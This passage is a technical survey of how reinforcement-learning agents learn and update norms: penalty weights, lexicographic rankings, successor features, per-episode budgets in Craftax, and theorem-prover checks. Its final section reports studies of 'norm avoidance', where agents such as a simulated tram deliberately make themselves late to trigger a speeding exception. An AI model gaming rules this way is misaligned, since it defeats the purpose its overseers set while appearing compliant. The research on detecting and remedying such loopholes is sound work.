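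The *Pac-Man* rating has a related weakness, since it divides the number of violations by the maximum possible. If the designer added power pellets so that an agent could eat eight ghosts instead of four, each ghost eaten would count half as much.

Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that any voting rule avoids all such flaws. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns two reasonable requirements: if every voter prefers one option to another, the group shouldn't choose the worse one, and adding an irrelevant option shouldn't change the choice. The theorem shows that a voting rule without chance can meet both only if a single voter always determines the outcome. A strict ranking of norms meets both because the top norm determines the choice whenever the options differ under it, which is also why the car never leaves the garage.

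The credences may need to change with the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. The case for saving the insulin depends on a forecast that the blockade will last, which the robot's limited computer can't make reliably. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

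If the robot uses different credences for each action, it can choose an action that every theory rates lower. Suppose two theories rate action A at 10 and 2, and action B at 9 and 1, so both rate A higher. If the credences are 10% and 90% for A but 90% and 10% for B, A scores 2.8 and B scores 8.2. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't think it is necessarily a fault. A designer could take it as a reason to use the same credences for every action and correct the unreliable forecast instead.

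## What happens when the norms change?

A norm can change after an agent is trained. A city might open a private garden to couriers, lift a speed limit for ambulances or pass a new rule. How much work the designer must do to update the agent depends on what it stored during training.

An agent trained with the 2024 restraining bolt stores one number for each action in each state. Suppose the entry for crossing a garden is 20. That could mean 60 points of task reward minus 40 points of penalties, or 20 points of task reward and no penalty. If the city now allows crossing, the entry should be 60 in the first case and 20 in the second. The designer can't tell from the table which case applies, so they have to remove the penalty and train the agent again. Continuing from the old table may save some time, but the agent has learned to avoid the garden, so it will discover the change only when it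 explores at random.

### Switching a norm off

With a separate table for each norm, the designer can leave the tables alone and change how the agent combines them. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues have the agent pick the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\varphi_i, t)\; r_i\; Q_{-\varphi_i}(s,a)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the task, $r_i$ is the weight of norm $i$, and $Q_{-\varphi_i}$ is the negative of the expected discounted number of violations of that norm. The function $f(\varphi_i, t)$ is 1 if the norm is in force at step $t$ and 0 if it is suspended. In the garden example, the agent has stored a value of 60 for the task and −1 for the norm, and the norm's weight is 40. Setting $f$ to 0 immediately raises the total from 20 to 60.

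They tested this on the merchant with a permission that starts late. The merchant is forbidden to extract wood, and the calculated weight of this prohibition is 88.1. From step 15 onward, it may extract wood if it is carrying none. The permission has a weight of −88.1, which cancels the penalty exactly, but $f$ keeps this weight at 0 for the first 15 steps. The trained merchant passed the first tree without cutting it, took wood from a second tree after the permission started, and then left the other trees alone.

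An agent that chooses this way can't prepare for a change in norms, even if the timing is known in advance, because its tables don't record the time. If the merchant would do better to wait near the first tree until step 15, the agent can't discover this.

### What the old estimates leave out

Each table describes what happens if the agent takes an action and then carries on as it did in training. When the norms change, the agent should carry on differently, but the tables don't account for that.

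A hypothetical courier can stay on the road, for 0 points, or make a detour to a garden gate, which loses it 1 point. At the gate it can turn back, or it can cross the garden, which earns 6 points but breaks a norm with a penalty of 7. There is no discounting. During training the courier learns to turn back at the gate, because crossing would lose it a point after the penalty. Its table therefore gives the detour a task value of −1 and no violations.

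Now the designer suspends the norm. The best plan is to walk to the gate and cross, for a total of 5. But at the start, the courier still compares 0 for the road with −1 for the detour, so it stays on the road. If it were placed at the gate, it would cross. Similarly, if the designer suspended the garden rule in an emergency so that the courier could deliver a medicine by noon, the courier could still take the slow road.

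The merchant's test was easier than this if the second tree was already on its route, because only its choice at the tree had to change. Neufeld and colleagues show the merchant's path but do not compare it with that of an agent retrained for the new rules.

Reweighting comes with a modest guarantee. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that picks the best action according to accurate values of its old policy does at least as well as that policy. So under the new weights, the courier scores no lower than it would if it ignored the change.

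That helps little when the designer switches a norm on. Suppose the courier trained with no garden rule and has two lanes. The left lane earns 8 points but ends in a garden with no way round. The right lane also leads to a garden, and the courier earns 6 points by crossing it or 5 by walking round. Without the rule it would cross, so its tables list one violation for each lane. Any penalty the designer adds lowers both lanes' scores equally, and the left lane stays 2 points ahead. The courier takes the left lane and has to cross the garden, although it could have complied by taking the right lane and walking round.

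It is therefore safer to train with every norm in force and suspend norms afterwards. Restoring a suspended norm brings back exactly the policy the agent had learned, provided the agent has not updated its tables while the norm was suspended.

### What the designer has to calculate again

Suspending a norm can also make the weights on the other norms wrong. The merchant's prohibition on dangerous squares needed a weight of only 2.9 while the duty to unload under attack was also in force. If the designer suspends that duty, 2.9 may be too low to keep the merchant off those squares. Neufeld and colleagues say that the designer may need to solve the linear program again, with the suspended norm's weight fixed at 0, but can keep the same convex hull.

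The hull covers all positive weights for the norms, and in a finite environment that is enough, because a policy that is best for every sufficiently small weight is also best at zero. Other changes go further:

| Change | Convex hull | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or restore a norm | Reuse | May need solving again |
| Rank the norms differently | Reuse | Solve again |
| Add a norm, or alter what one requires | Recompute | Solve again |
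| Change the map or the task reward | Recompute | Solve again |

Moving the merchant's deadline from sunset to noon belongs in the third row because it changes which histories count as violations. A new norm also has no table of its own, and if it depends on the past, the agent's existing tables have no entries for the states of the norm's automaton.

New weights from the linear program don't correct the old tables either, so the agent may have to train again to find the best policy for those weights.

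### Keeping several old policies

The courier at the gate would have done better with a second set of tables, learned without the norm, in which the detour is worth 5. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to use such a library. Their "successor features" are separate value estimates for each part of the reward, learned for one policy at a time. When the weights change to $\vec{w}$, the agent re-scores every stored policy $\pi_j$ and takes the action with the highest score in any of them:

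$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{j}\ \vec{w}\cdot\vec{Q}^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

This is called generalised policy improvement, and with accurate estimates it provably does at least as well as every policy in the library. With both sets of tables, the courier crosses the garden when the norm is suspended and keeps to the road when it is in force.

Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the result can fall short of the best policy. If the stored policies are optimal for weights $\vec{w}_j$, the loss is at most

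$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\ \phi_{\max}\ \min_j \lVert \vec{w}-\vec{w}_j \rVert$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the largest reward vector the agent can receive in one step. The loss is small if the agent has already trained with similar weights. For norms, however, the weights tend to jump. Suspending a norm with a weight of 88.1 moves the weights by 88.1, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is at least 1,762 points, which promises almost nothing.

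In a four-room test where the values of objects changed every 20,000 steps, the method earned more than twice as much reward as an older way of reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) showed in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* that successor features are the same as the value estimates of multi-objective learning. If the library contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights, generalised policy improvement finds the best policy for any new weights with no further training. Their algorithm builds the library by repeatedly training a policy for the weights where the existing policies might be furthest from the best.

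In a small treasure-hunting game, combining three stored policies recovered every policy on the hull. In another test, the weights changed every 10,000 steps, and the method always did as well as or better than the alternatives, while an ordinary deep Q-network had trouble keeping up. These tests had two to four objectives. With many norms, the hull can be very large, and each stored policy needs a separate estimate for every norm.

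### Giving the weights to the network

A designer can instead train one neural network that takes the weights as an input, alongside the state. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced such a network. It is trained on each piece of experience under both the current weights and a random earlier set, because otherwise it may forget how to behave under weights it hasn't been trained on recently. The designer can then suspend a norm by changing one input, and the network's estimates, unlike those in the fixed tables, are meant to describe the policy for the new weights.

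The agent may not respond to that input, however. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested one such agent in three games, giving it 30 different sets of weights in each. For every objective, they measured the rank correlation between its weight and the return the agent earned on it. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brought a higher return, and a negative value means it tended to bring a lower one.

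| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| *Tetris* | Combos 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Battle arena | Experience 0.74, deaths 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| *Snake* | Deaths 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |

If the corpse objective in *Snake* were a norm, raising the penalty for breaking it would have tended to increase violations. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a flaw in their design of that reward. The usual measures of multi-objective learning did not reveal this kind of problem. In the battle arena, an agent that ignored the weights scored 1.33 on hypervolume, a standard measure of how good and varied a set of results is, while the agent that responded to them scored only 0.37.

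They also shifted the weights halfway through a game of *Tetris*, from combos and fast drops to rotation alone. The agent soon began rotating pieces much more often, without retraining. This was a single illustrative game, and rotation was one of the objectives the agent had learned to control well.

How well the network handles new weights depends largely on which weights it saw in training. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with each objective alone and with all of them weighted equally, then tested them on the full range of weights. Two leading methods did notably worse than after full training, while their own method barely declined. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about a common shortcut, which replaces the weights requested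 in an episode with ones that match what the agent achieved. With this shortcut, a hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps trains on one narrow trade-off, regardless of the weights the designer requested.

A little extra training can help, but it doesn't always. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a pretrained policy 1,000 more training updates for objective weights it had not seen. On all six tasks, the pretrained policy beat one trained from scratch, but on one task its hypervolume fell from 1.95 before the updates to 1.89 after them.

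### Norms that are entirely new

None of these networks has an input for a norm that didn't exist during training. Chen and colleagues' method may get round this. It uses one network to summarise any reward function as a short list of numbers, by averaging over stored experience, and another to turn that list into Q-values. In their test, an agent trained on two objectives for the hopping robot transferred effectively, without retraining, to versions with three and four objectives, which added rewards such as jump height.

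In principle, a designer could add a norm the same way, by assigning −1 to every stored step that breaks it. But violations may be rare, whereas jump height gives the agent a signal at nearly every step, and Chen and colleagues say their method needs better exploration when rewards are sparse. A rule like the merchant's sunset deadline would also need its automaton, and the networks never took the automaton's states as input.

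In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) use a program to break a new rule, written as a temporal-logic formula, into steps of the form "reach this while avoiding that", a kind of step the agent has practised in training. Their agents followed formulas they had never seen, substantially better than earlier methods did. The new formula has to use features that the agent can already sense. It also acts as a strict constraint, because it can't become true again once the agent has broken it. A contrary-to-duty obligation would therefore still need separate treatment.

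### Asking people to compare outcomes

So far the designer has known the new weights, or at least the new ranking. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, find the weights by asking someone to compare outcomes. Their program first learns a reward function from each of several sets of demonstrations. It then keeps a probability distribution over the weights and repeatedly shows a person two episodes, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$. It assumes that the person prefers the first with probability

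$$p(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \vec{w}) = \frac{e^{\vec{w}\cdot\vec{r}(\tau_i)}}{e^{\vec{w}\cdot\vec{r}(\tau_i)} + e^{\vec{w}\cdot\vec{r}(\tau_j)}}$$

where $\vec{r}(\tau)$ is the list of an episode's total rewards. Each answer makes some weights more likely and others less so, and the agent trains on the average weights until the next question.

For example, suppose that a norm's weight is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and a person compares two episodes. The first earned 3 points with one violation, and the second earned no points with no violations. The person has a 12% chance of preferring the second episode if the weight is 1, and an 88% chance if it is 5. If they do prefer the second, that single answer raises the probability that the weight is 5 from 50% to 88%. The program looks for pairs of episodes whose comparison will rule out as many weights as possible, whichever episode the person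 prefers.

In one test, an agent had to rescue six people from a small grid and spend time using a fire extinguisher. After asking 25 questions, it saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. A well-known method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone asked 1,000 questions, saved 5.6 people and spent 12 steps at the extinguisher. The comparison is uneven because this method had neither the demonstrations nor the ready-made reward for fighting the fire. A program answered all the questions. In a second test, results were sharply worse when one in ten answers was random.

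*MORAL* has limitations when norms change. The agent keeps training between questions, for 8 million steps in the second test, and Peschl and colleagues started a new run for each set of preferences. Old answers also keep their influence. In the example above, cancelling 25 answers given under the old norm would take 25 opposite answers, so a designer would do better to start afresh.

Answers to the agent's questions can only change how it weighs the norms already present in the demonstrations. When Peschl and colleagues gave answers that favoured breaking vases, the agent still broke fewer of them as training went on, because both sets of demonstrations showed vases being avoided. This limit protects a shared norm from a malicious user, but it would also prevent people from legitimately repealing that norm.

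Later work has extended methods that learn rewards from comparisons. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results comparable to those of a method given the true rewards, including in simulated motorway driving. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward function from each teacher's comparisons.

### Adjusting during use

In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that adapts to its user without asking explicit questions. The agent would learn a range of policies in advance, watch the user's reactions, such as facial expressions, and switch policy when the user seems unhappy. They report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the agent can be corrected only after it has misbehaved. That may be tolerable for personal preferences, such as how much detail an answer should contain, but the method suits legal norms poorly,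 because a car should not exceed the speed limit just because its passenger is impatient.

An agent can also keep learning while in use. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) presents two algorithms for agents that distribute energy in a small electricity grid and adapt when the reward function changes to represent a change in ethics. The designer doesn't need to store policies, but the agents learn about each new norm by breaking it in real use rather than in a simulator.

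Most of these measurements come from games and simulated robots with objectives such as speed and energy use. Few tests involve changing norms. *NormGym*, where newcomers have to work out a community's rules, keeps the norms fixed and leaves changing ones to future work. Language models did much better there when somebody stated the norm, so announcing a change to them may work better than leaving them to infer it from sanctions.

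## Which methods do better when compared directly?

Most of the studies described so far test one method in one environment. To compare methods fairly, researchers must train the same kind of agent in the same environment, change only how it learns the norm, and count violations the same way for every method. Singh and colleagues came closest in 2026, with 183 training runs in *Craftax*, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores a newly generated world.

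### Four methods in one game

They wrote three tasks, each with one norm that the agent was supposed to profit from breaking:

| Task | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| No Killing | Killing a harmless creature, such as a cow, for food (the agent could farm plants instead) |
| Sustainability | Each unit of wood beyond 8 in an episode |
| Proportional Force | Killing a hostile creature that was more than 5 squares away |

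The basic penalty is 10 points per violation, and the four methods use it differently:

| Method | What the agent faces | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | It loses 10 points per violation | Play continues, or the episode ends at the first or fourth violation |
| Linear weight | It loses 10 points times a weight | Weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 |
| Lagrangian | It loses an amount that the program adjusts to meet a limit on the average | 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode |
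| Per-episode budget | It keeps its return only if the episode stays within the budget | 0, 1, 2 or 4 violations |

The first two methods overlap, because a linear weight of 1 amounts to the fixed penalty without an early ending. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and type of network, and trained for a billion steps. Each setting had three runs with different random seeds.

Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in a version of the game that records violations but doesn't penalise them or end the episode. They ran about 2,400 episodes per setting. They counted creature deaths directly, because the game's achievement flags register only the first kill of each type in an episode.

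The budget agents may have had an advantage because they could see their running totals of reward and violations, which they need to work out how much of the budget is left. To check whether this information alone could explain the results, Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to some agents with linear weights.

### The averages look alike

Without a norm, the agent earned a return of 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Fixed penalties, linear weights and a budget of zero each brought violations close to zero, but reduced the return by 5.2 to 6.2 points, or about 16%. The Lagrangian agents didn't have to be that strict, because even their tightest limit allowed one violation every two episodes. At looser settings, a budget of one kill per episode reduced the return by 2.9 points and a Lagrangian limit of 0.5 reduced it by 2.7, a difference well within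 the margin of error. On a plot of mean return against mean violations, all four methods lie on roughly the same curve.

Theory predicts that no method can rise above this curve. By choosing between policies at random, as the coin-tossing courier did, an agent can fill any dent in the curve of best achievable averages. Every point on a curve without dents is the best for some weight, possibly tied with others. An agent with well-chosen linear weights can therefore reach the best averages, provided it mixes policies where they tie. Singh and colleagues remark that if another method had seemed to do better, the linear agents would probably have been poorly tuned.

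A per-episode budget can still do worse on averages. It did for the courier, because the second garden was worth more than the first. In No Killing, the first kill seems to bring most of the benefit, since raising the budget from 1 to 2 to 4 did not raise the return (34.2, 34.0 and 33.2). If each further kill is worth less than the one before, spreading kills evenly over episodes also gives the best averages, which is probably why the per-episode budget did no worse on averages here.

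### The worst episodes differ

The methods differ in how they spread violations over episodes. These are the No Killing agents that Singh and colleagues compared at similar returns:

| Method | Mean return | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, limit 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
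| Linear weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last two columns are closely related. For the budget agent, 0.4% of all episodes had two kills, which is 4% of the worst tenth. The rest of the worst tenth had one kill each, so the average for the worst tenth is 1.04.

The Lagrangian agent is the closest match for the budget agent, with nearly the same return and rate of violations. The budget agent did better by only about nine episodes in a thousand. The two figures for the worst tenth have margins of error of 0.07 and 0.03, and the resulting ranges only just avoid overlapping.

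The gap to the linear agent is much larger, partly because that agent committed nearly twice as many violations, so its worst episodes would look bad even if it spread its kills evenly. With a weight of 0.1, it lost only 1 point per kill, when a kill was worth about 2.5. Singh and colleagues call the comparison generous to the linear agent because its return is higher, but it earned that return with the extra violations. Another linear agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes. Its return was lower than the budget agent's and its worst episodes were still slightly worse, which supports the case for budgets, but by a much smaller margin.

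A linear agent that could see its running totals had a return of 32.5 and averaged 1.12 kills in its worst tenth. The ordinary linear agent had a similar return of 32.9, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the budget agent's result.

Wider budgets worked less well. An agent with a budget of four lost 1 point for each kill within the budget, the same penalty per kill as the linear agent with a weight of 0.1. The budget agent's worst tenth was similar to the linear agent's (2.10 versus 2.20), but its return was 2 points lower. Discounting may be the reason, because the budget method is exact only without it. Singh and colleagues estimate that their discount factor of 0.99 introduces an error of up to 3 or 4 points of return.

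On Sustainability the gap was wider. At a return of about 34.5, the budget agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55%. In their worst tenth of episodes, the budget agent averaged 1.14 violations and the Lagrangian agent 3.73. The budget agent's two figures are hard to reconcile, because if a tenth of its episodes had at least two violations, its worst tenth should average at least two. Either the three seeds behaved very differently or one of the figures is wrong. Training also broke down for one seed on this task.

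The Proportional Force task was a weak test, because even the agent without a norm made a forbidden attack only about 14 times in a million steps. It did reveal a problem with a variant of the budget method that learned its utility from comparisons of example episodes. None of the examples had more than one violation, and at high returns the learned utility was higher for three violations than for one.

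These results all come from one game with three seeds per setting. Two tables also seem to give different figures for how often the budget agent killed at all in No Killing, 48% and 56%. Since 48% is also the Lagrangian agent's figure, one of the two may be a mistake. Either way, the budget agent stayed within its budget but killed in about half of its episodes.

### Detecting violations with a theorem prover

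In *Craftax*, a short piece of code can detect each violation. Violations of other norms take some reasoning to detect. Suppose that Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent, that eating a person is not benevolent, and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. A program has to combine these three statements to work out that Pac-Man may not eat a blue ghost.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a theorem prover to check whether the agent's actions are forbidden. The prover uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. At each training step, a program translates the game state and the norms into this logic, and the prover checks the agent's action. If the action is forbidden, the agent gets −1 on a separate norm objective.

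Neufeld compared two ways of combining this objective with the game score: a weighted sum and a strict ranking that puts the norm first. The agents played 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games on a 5 by 3 grid with one ghost. In half of the tests, the prover also removed forbidden actions before the agent chose its move.

| Agent | Supervised during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
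|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm in training | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Strict ranking | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No norm in training | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| Strict ranking | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and the strict ranking led to the same policy, as expected with a single norm and a large enough weight. Agents trained with either method still violated the norm by eating a ghost in roughly one game in seven. Supervision stopped nearly all violations, but it badly hurt the performance of the agent trained without the norm, because that agent's plans could depend on actions it was no longer allowed to take. Training with the norm and then supervising the agent gave the best results.

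In a larger maze, where the agents estimated values from a few features of the game, the agent with a weighted sum won 91.9% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game. The agent with a strict ranking stayed where it started, because any move carried some risk of a violation. *RLVP* (2026) similarly reports that agents trained on a penalty with no reward for the outcome ended up with no task success on any seed.

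Neufeld describes the approach as effective whatever the size of the penalty. This claim rests on a proof, not on tests with several sizes. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's score on the norm objective, so the same policies still do best on it. The size of the penalty therefore doesn't matter when the objectives are strictly ranked. With a weighted sum, the designer still has to find a sufficient weight for the chosen penalty.

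### Counting violations

The 2022 method gives the same −1 whether an action breaks one norm or five. This is a problem for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another norm has been broken. A merchant under attack in a dangerous square has already broken one norm, so it gets −1 whether it unloads its goods as required or fights. Neufeld (2024) trained the merchant this way in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, and it fought because fighting let it keep its goods.

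The 2024 paper adds a count of the norms that each action breaks. The agent now chooses in three steps:

1. It keeps the actions with the best long-term value on the norm objective.
2. Among those, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms immediately.
3. Among those, it takes the one with the best value for the task.

Fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one, so the merchant unloads. On another map, the merchant could either enter a second dangerous square early or avoid it and have to cross two more later. It entered the square because long-term value comes first. The evidence is again one learned path per map, without failure rates.

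The long-term value still counts steps that contain a violation, not the violations themselves. Without discounting, an agent would prefer one step that breaks three norms to two steps that each break one. The violation count doesn't correct this, because it is used only when the long-term values are equal.

### Strict rankings with neural networks

Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a thesis at the same university, dealt with this by subtracting 1 for every norm an action breaks. Schiehl also let the agent treat nearly equal values as ties, so that a strict ranking could work with a neural network. The experiments used Neufeld's small maze, with five copies of each agent, 19,000 training games and 1,000 test games per copy:

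| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, no norm | 81.8% | 526 | 586 |
| Neural network, no norm | 94.5% | 735 | 993 |
| Table, norm ranked first | 95.5% | 556 | 37 |
| Neural network, norm ranked first | 95.0% | 545 | 1.2 |

Among the tabular agents, the one that followed the norm won more games than the one that didn't, probably because avoiding ghosts also kept it from being eaten.

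Schiehl also compared these agents with Neufeld's after 9,000 training games each. In 1,000 test games without supervision, Neufeld's agents ate 142 ghosts, the new agent with a table ate 118, and the one with a neural network ate none and won 98.7% of its games. This shows the network helped, but not that ranking works better than a penalty, because Schiehl didn't train a network with a penalty. The agents with networks also had to move on every turn, so they could not stand still the way Neufeld's agents did.

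In the full-size maze, the network with the norm won only 3% of its games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games. The network without the norm won 17% and ate fewer ghosts, 1,080. Both win rates were low, probably because 9,000 training games were too few. The penalised *Pac-Man* agents of 2026 did far better in a large maze, but their training and inputs were different, so the results can't be compared directly.

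Schiehl also built a corridor where Pac-Man couldn't win and where eating the orange ghost was less bad than eating the blue one. An agent with a table stood still in every game and lost without eating a ghost. When Schiehl forced it to move, it always ate the orange ghost.

### Weighted sums and rankings on the road

Traffic rules have an obvious ranking, with safety first, then the law, then comfort. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, compared a strict ranking with weighted sums for 25 driving rules in a simulator. Their car replans its path many times a second instead of learning a policy. The planner must solve one optimisation problem for each level and another for performance to follow the ranking exactly, but only one problem in total with a weighted sum.

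Engineers usually set such weights far apart, for example at 100, 10 and 1. When Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights from driving logs, nine of the eleven scenario types needed nearly equal weights. Where they could calculate a minimum weight for comfort, it was about 89, compared with 10 under the usual method. The merchant's lower-ranked norms also sometimes needed large weights. The weighted planner was about twice as precise on legal rules with the calculated weights as with weights set the usual way.

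But no single set of weights reproduced the ranking at all the moments the researchers sampled in a drive. Weights that worked at one moment typically failed at the next. They suggest using a weighted sum, monitoring it, and solving the full ranking when the weights stop working, though their monitor catches only some of the failures. The proof that sufficient weights always exist doesn't apply here, because it covers only finite environments and a car has infinitely many possible paths.

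The weights used to learn a policy don't have to match the ranking at every moment, as long as they make the right policy best overall. This study is therefore a reason for caution about reusing weights in new situations, but it doesn't test penalties in reinforcement learning.

### Which method is best depends on the measure

No method consistently achieves better average compliance. In *Craftax* the methods fell on the same curve, and in Neufeld's small maze the weighted sum and the ranking gave identical results. The method can still affect how well the agent learns. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents had to collect data and then go to set positions. Over 30 trials per method, they took an average of 18 steps with a Lagrangian penalty, 28 with no penalty for failing to finish, and 106 with one large fixed penalty. The requirement was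 part of the task, not a norm, but the result fits the earlier evidence that large penalties can slow learning.

The per-episode budget has done best at limiting violations in the worst episodes, but almost all the evidence comes from *Craftax*. None of the other comparisons here report how violations were spread over episodes. A designer who cares only about averages has little reason to prefer a budget, and Singh and colleagues themselves recommend the Lagrangian as the simplest good choice in that case.

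Computing time depends heavily on how the program detects violations. In Schiehl's small maze, training and testing took 40 minutes for an ordinary neural network and almost 8 hours for one that followed the norm, partly because the program called the theorem prover after every action. Neufeld's 2024 paper avoids these calls by working out in advance how many norms each action breaks under every combination of labels. Building this list took 0.48 seconds and cut the time for 3,000 episodes of the merchant's training from 4.5 seconds to 0.02. The list can double in length with each label used in the norms, so 30 labels could mean over a billion combinations.

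None of these studies measured how much work each method takes to set up, but research on self-driving cars gives some idea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that most studies combine rewards in a weighted sum. Separate objectives don't necessarily remove hand-tuning. The agent in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) can adapt to a passenger's preferences, but its core reward still contains about a dozen hand-set numbers, such as penalties for collisions, leaving the road and idling.

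Careful tuning may not be enough either. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), penalties based on the distance to a stopping point made the car stop too early. With smaller distances, the car learned to break the rule without incurring the penalty. The researchers solved this by adding an imaginary car for the agent to stop behind. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids choosing weights by training on each traffic rule separately, but it had to add a reward for progress because the agent's value estimates fell as the car approached its destination.

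The survey also describes CaRL, a method that mainly rewards completing the route and handles violations by ending the episode or multiplying the reward by a factor. Alcaraz points out that multiplying a negative reward by zero raises it, and that a second violation then adds no further penalty. A factor of one half would reduce a positive reward with each further violation, but it would still raise a negative one.

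## Can an agent keep the rules and still defeat their purpose?

The comparisons so far judge agents by how many violations they commit, but an agent that commits none can still defeat a rule's purpose. One example is the simulated taxi that reached the lawful maximum of 140.5 points. Alcaraz's rules allowed it to drive fast only when it was late, which they defined as carrying a passenger in the evening. The taxi lost half as many points for a fast move as for a slow one, and in this version of the task it lost nothing by waiting without a passenger. So it waited for evening and then drove fast.

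An agent can follow the letter of a norm and use a loophole to escape its purpose. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this norm avoidance. People do it too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some adopted dogs partly because owners could still go out to walk them. Alcaraz thinks we should tolerate this in people, who have a right to own a dog, but can demand ideal behaviour from a machine, which has no such rights. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, had already complained that no proposal in machine ethics dealt with the spirit of a norm as well as its wording.

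### The tram that makes itself late

In Alcaraz's terms, an exception "defeats" a norm when it lifts it. An agent that then does what the norm forbids fails to comply, but commits no violation. Let $C$ be −1 if the agent fails to comply and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be −1 if an exception has defeated the norm and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is

$$V = \min(0,\; C - D)$$

Speeding without an excuse gives $V = -1$, and speeding with one gives $V = 0$.

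Alcaraz accepts two excuses for non-compliance with a defeated norm. Either outside causes defeated the norm and no compliant route leads to the goal, or the agent defeated it on a fully compliant route to a goal that it couldn't have reached otherwise. Anything else is norm avoidance. (The formal definition requires both conditions at once, but it then condemns behaviour that Alcaraz's own tests count as correct, so one excuse must be enough.)

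One of those tests concerns a tram that must obey the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. Suppose it earns a point for every passenger it delivers on time. Twenty people are on board at the departure time, and speeding now would bring a 1,000-point penalty. The tram waits five minutes, and ten more people board. It is now behind schedule, so the exception applies, and it speeds, arrives on time and collects 30 points. Both $C$ and $D$ are −1, so $V$ is 0.

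| Choice at the stop | Violations | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on time and obey the limit | 0 | 20 |
| Wait, then speed | 0 | 30 |

A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the tram never incurs it. Separate objectives don't help by themselves either, because both choices score 0 on the norm. The tram therefore picks whichever does better on the task, however the objectives are weighted and even if they are strictly ranked. The merchant that dawdled to collect compliance rewards stopped once the designer penalised violations instead, but the tram exploits the exception, which is part of the norm.

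A designer who foresees this can rewrite the exception to cover only delays the tram didn't cause. An automaton can record whether the tram stayed too long at the stop. Alcaraz's remedies are meant for loopholes that nobody foresaw.

### Tracking who created the exception

The remedies give the agent extra value estimates, including one for how likely each norm is to be defeated. The agent counts as responsible for defeating a norm if it could have chosen an action that made defeat less likely. It keeps a record of this, and any later non-compliance with that norm, which I call "blameworthy" below, counts against it.

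The three remedies compare actions in different orders:

| Remedy | What the agent compares, in order |
|---|---|
| Lex | Violations, blameworthy non-compliance, reward |
| Lex-C | Violations, blameworthy non-compliance, goals reached, all non-compliance, reward |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but it forgives non-compliance if the agent defeated the norm while properly pursuing another goal |

Under all three, the tram leaves on time. Waiting and leaving still tie on violations, but waiting leads to blameworthy speeding, so the agent rejects waiting before comparing rewards.

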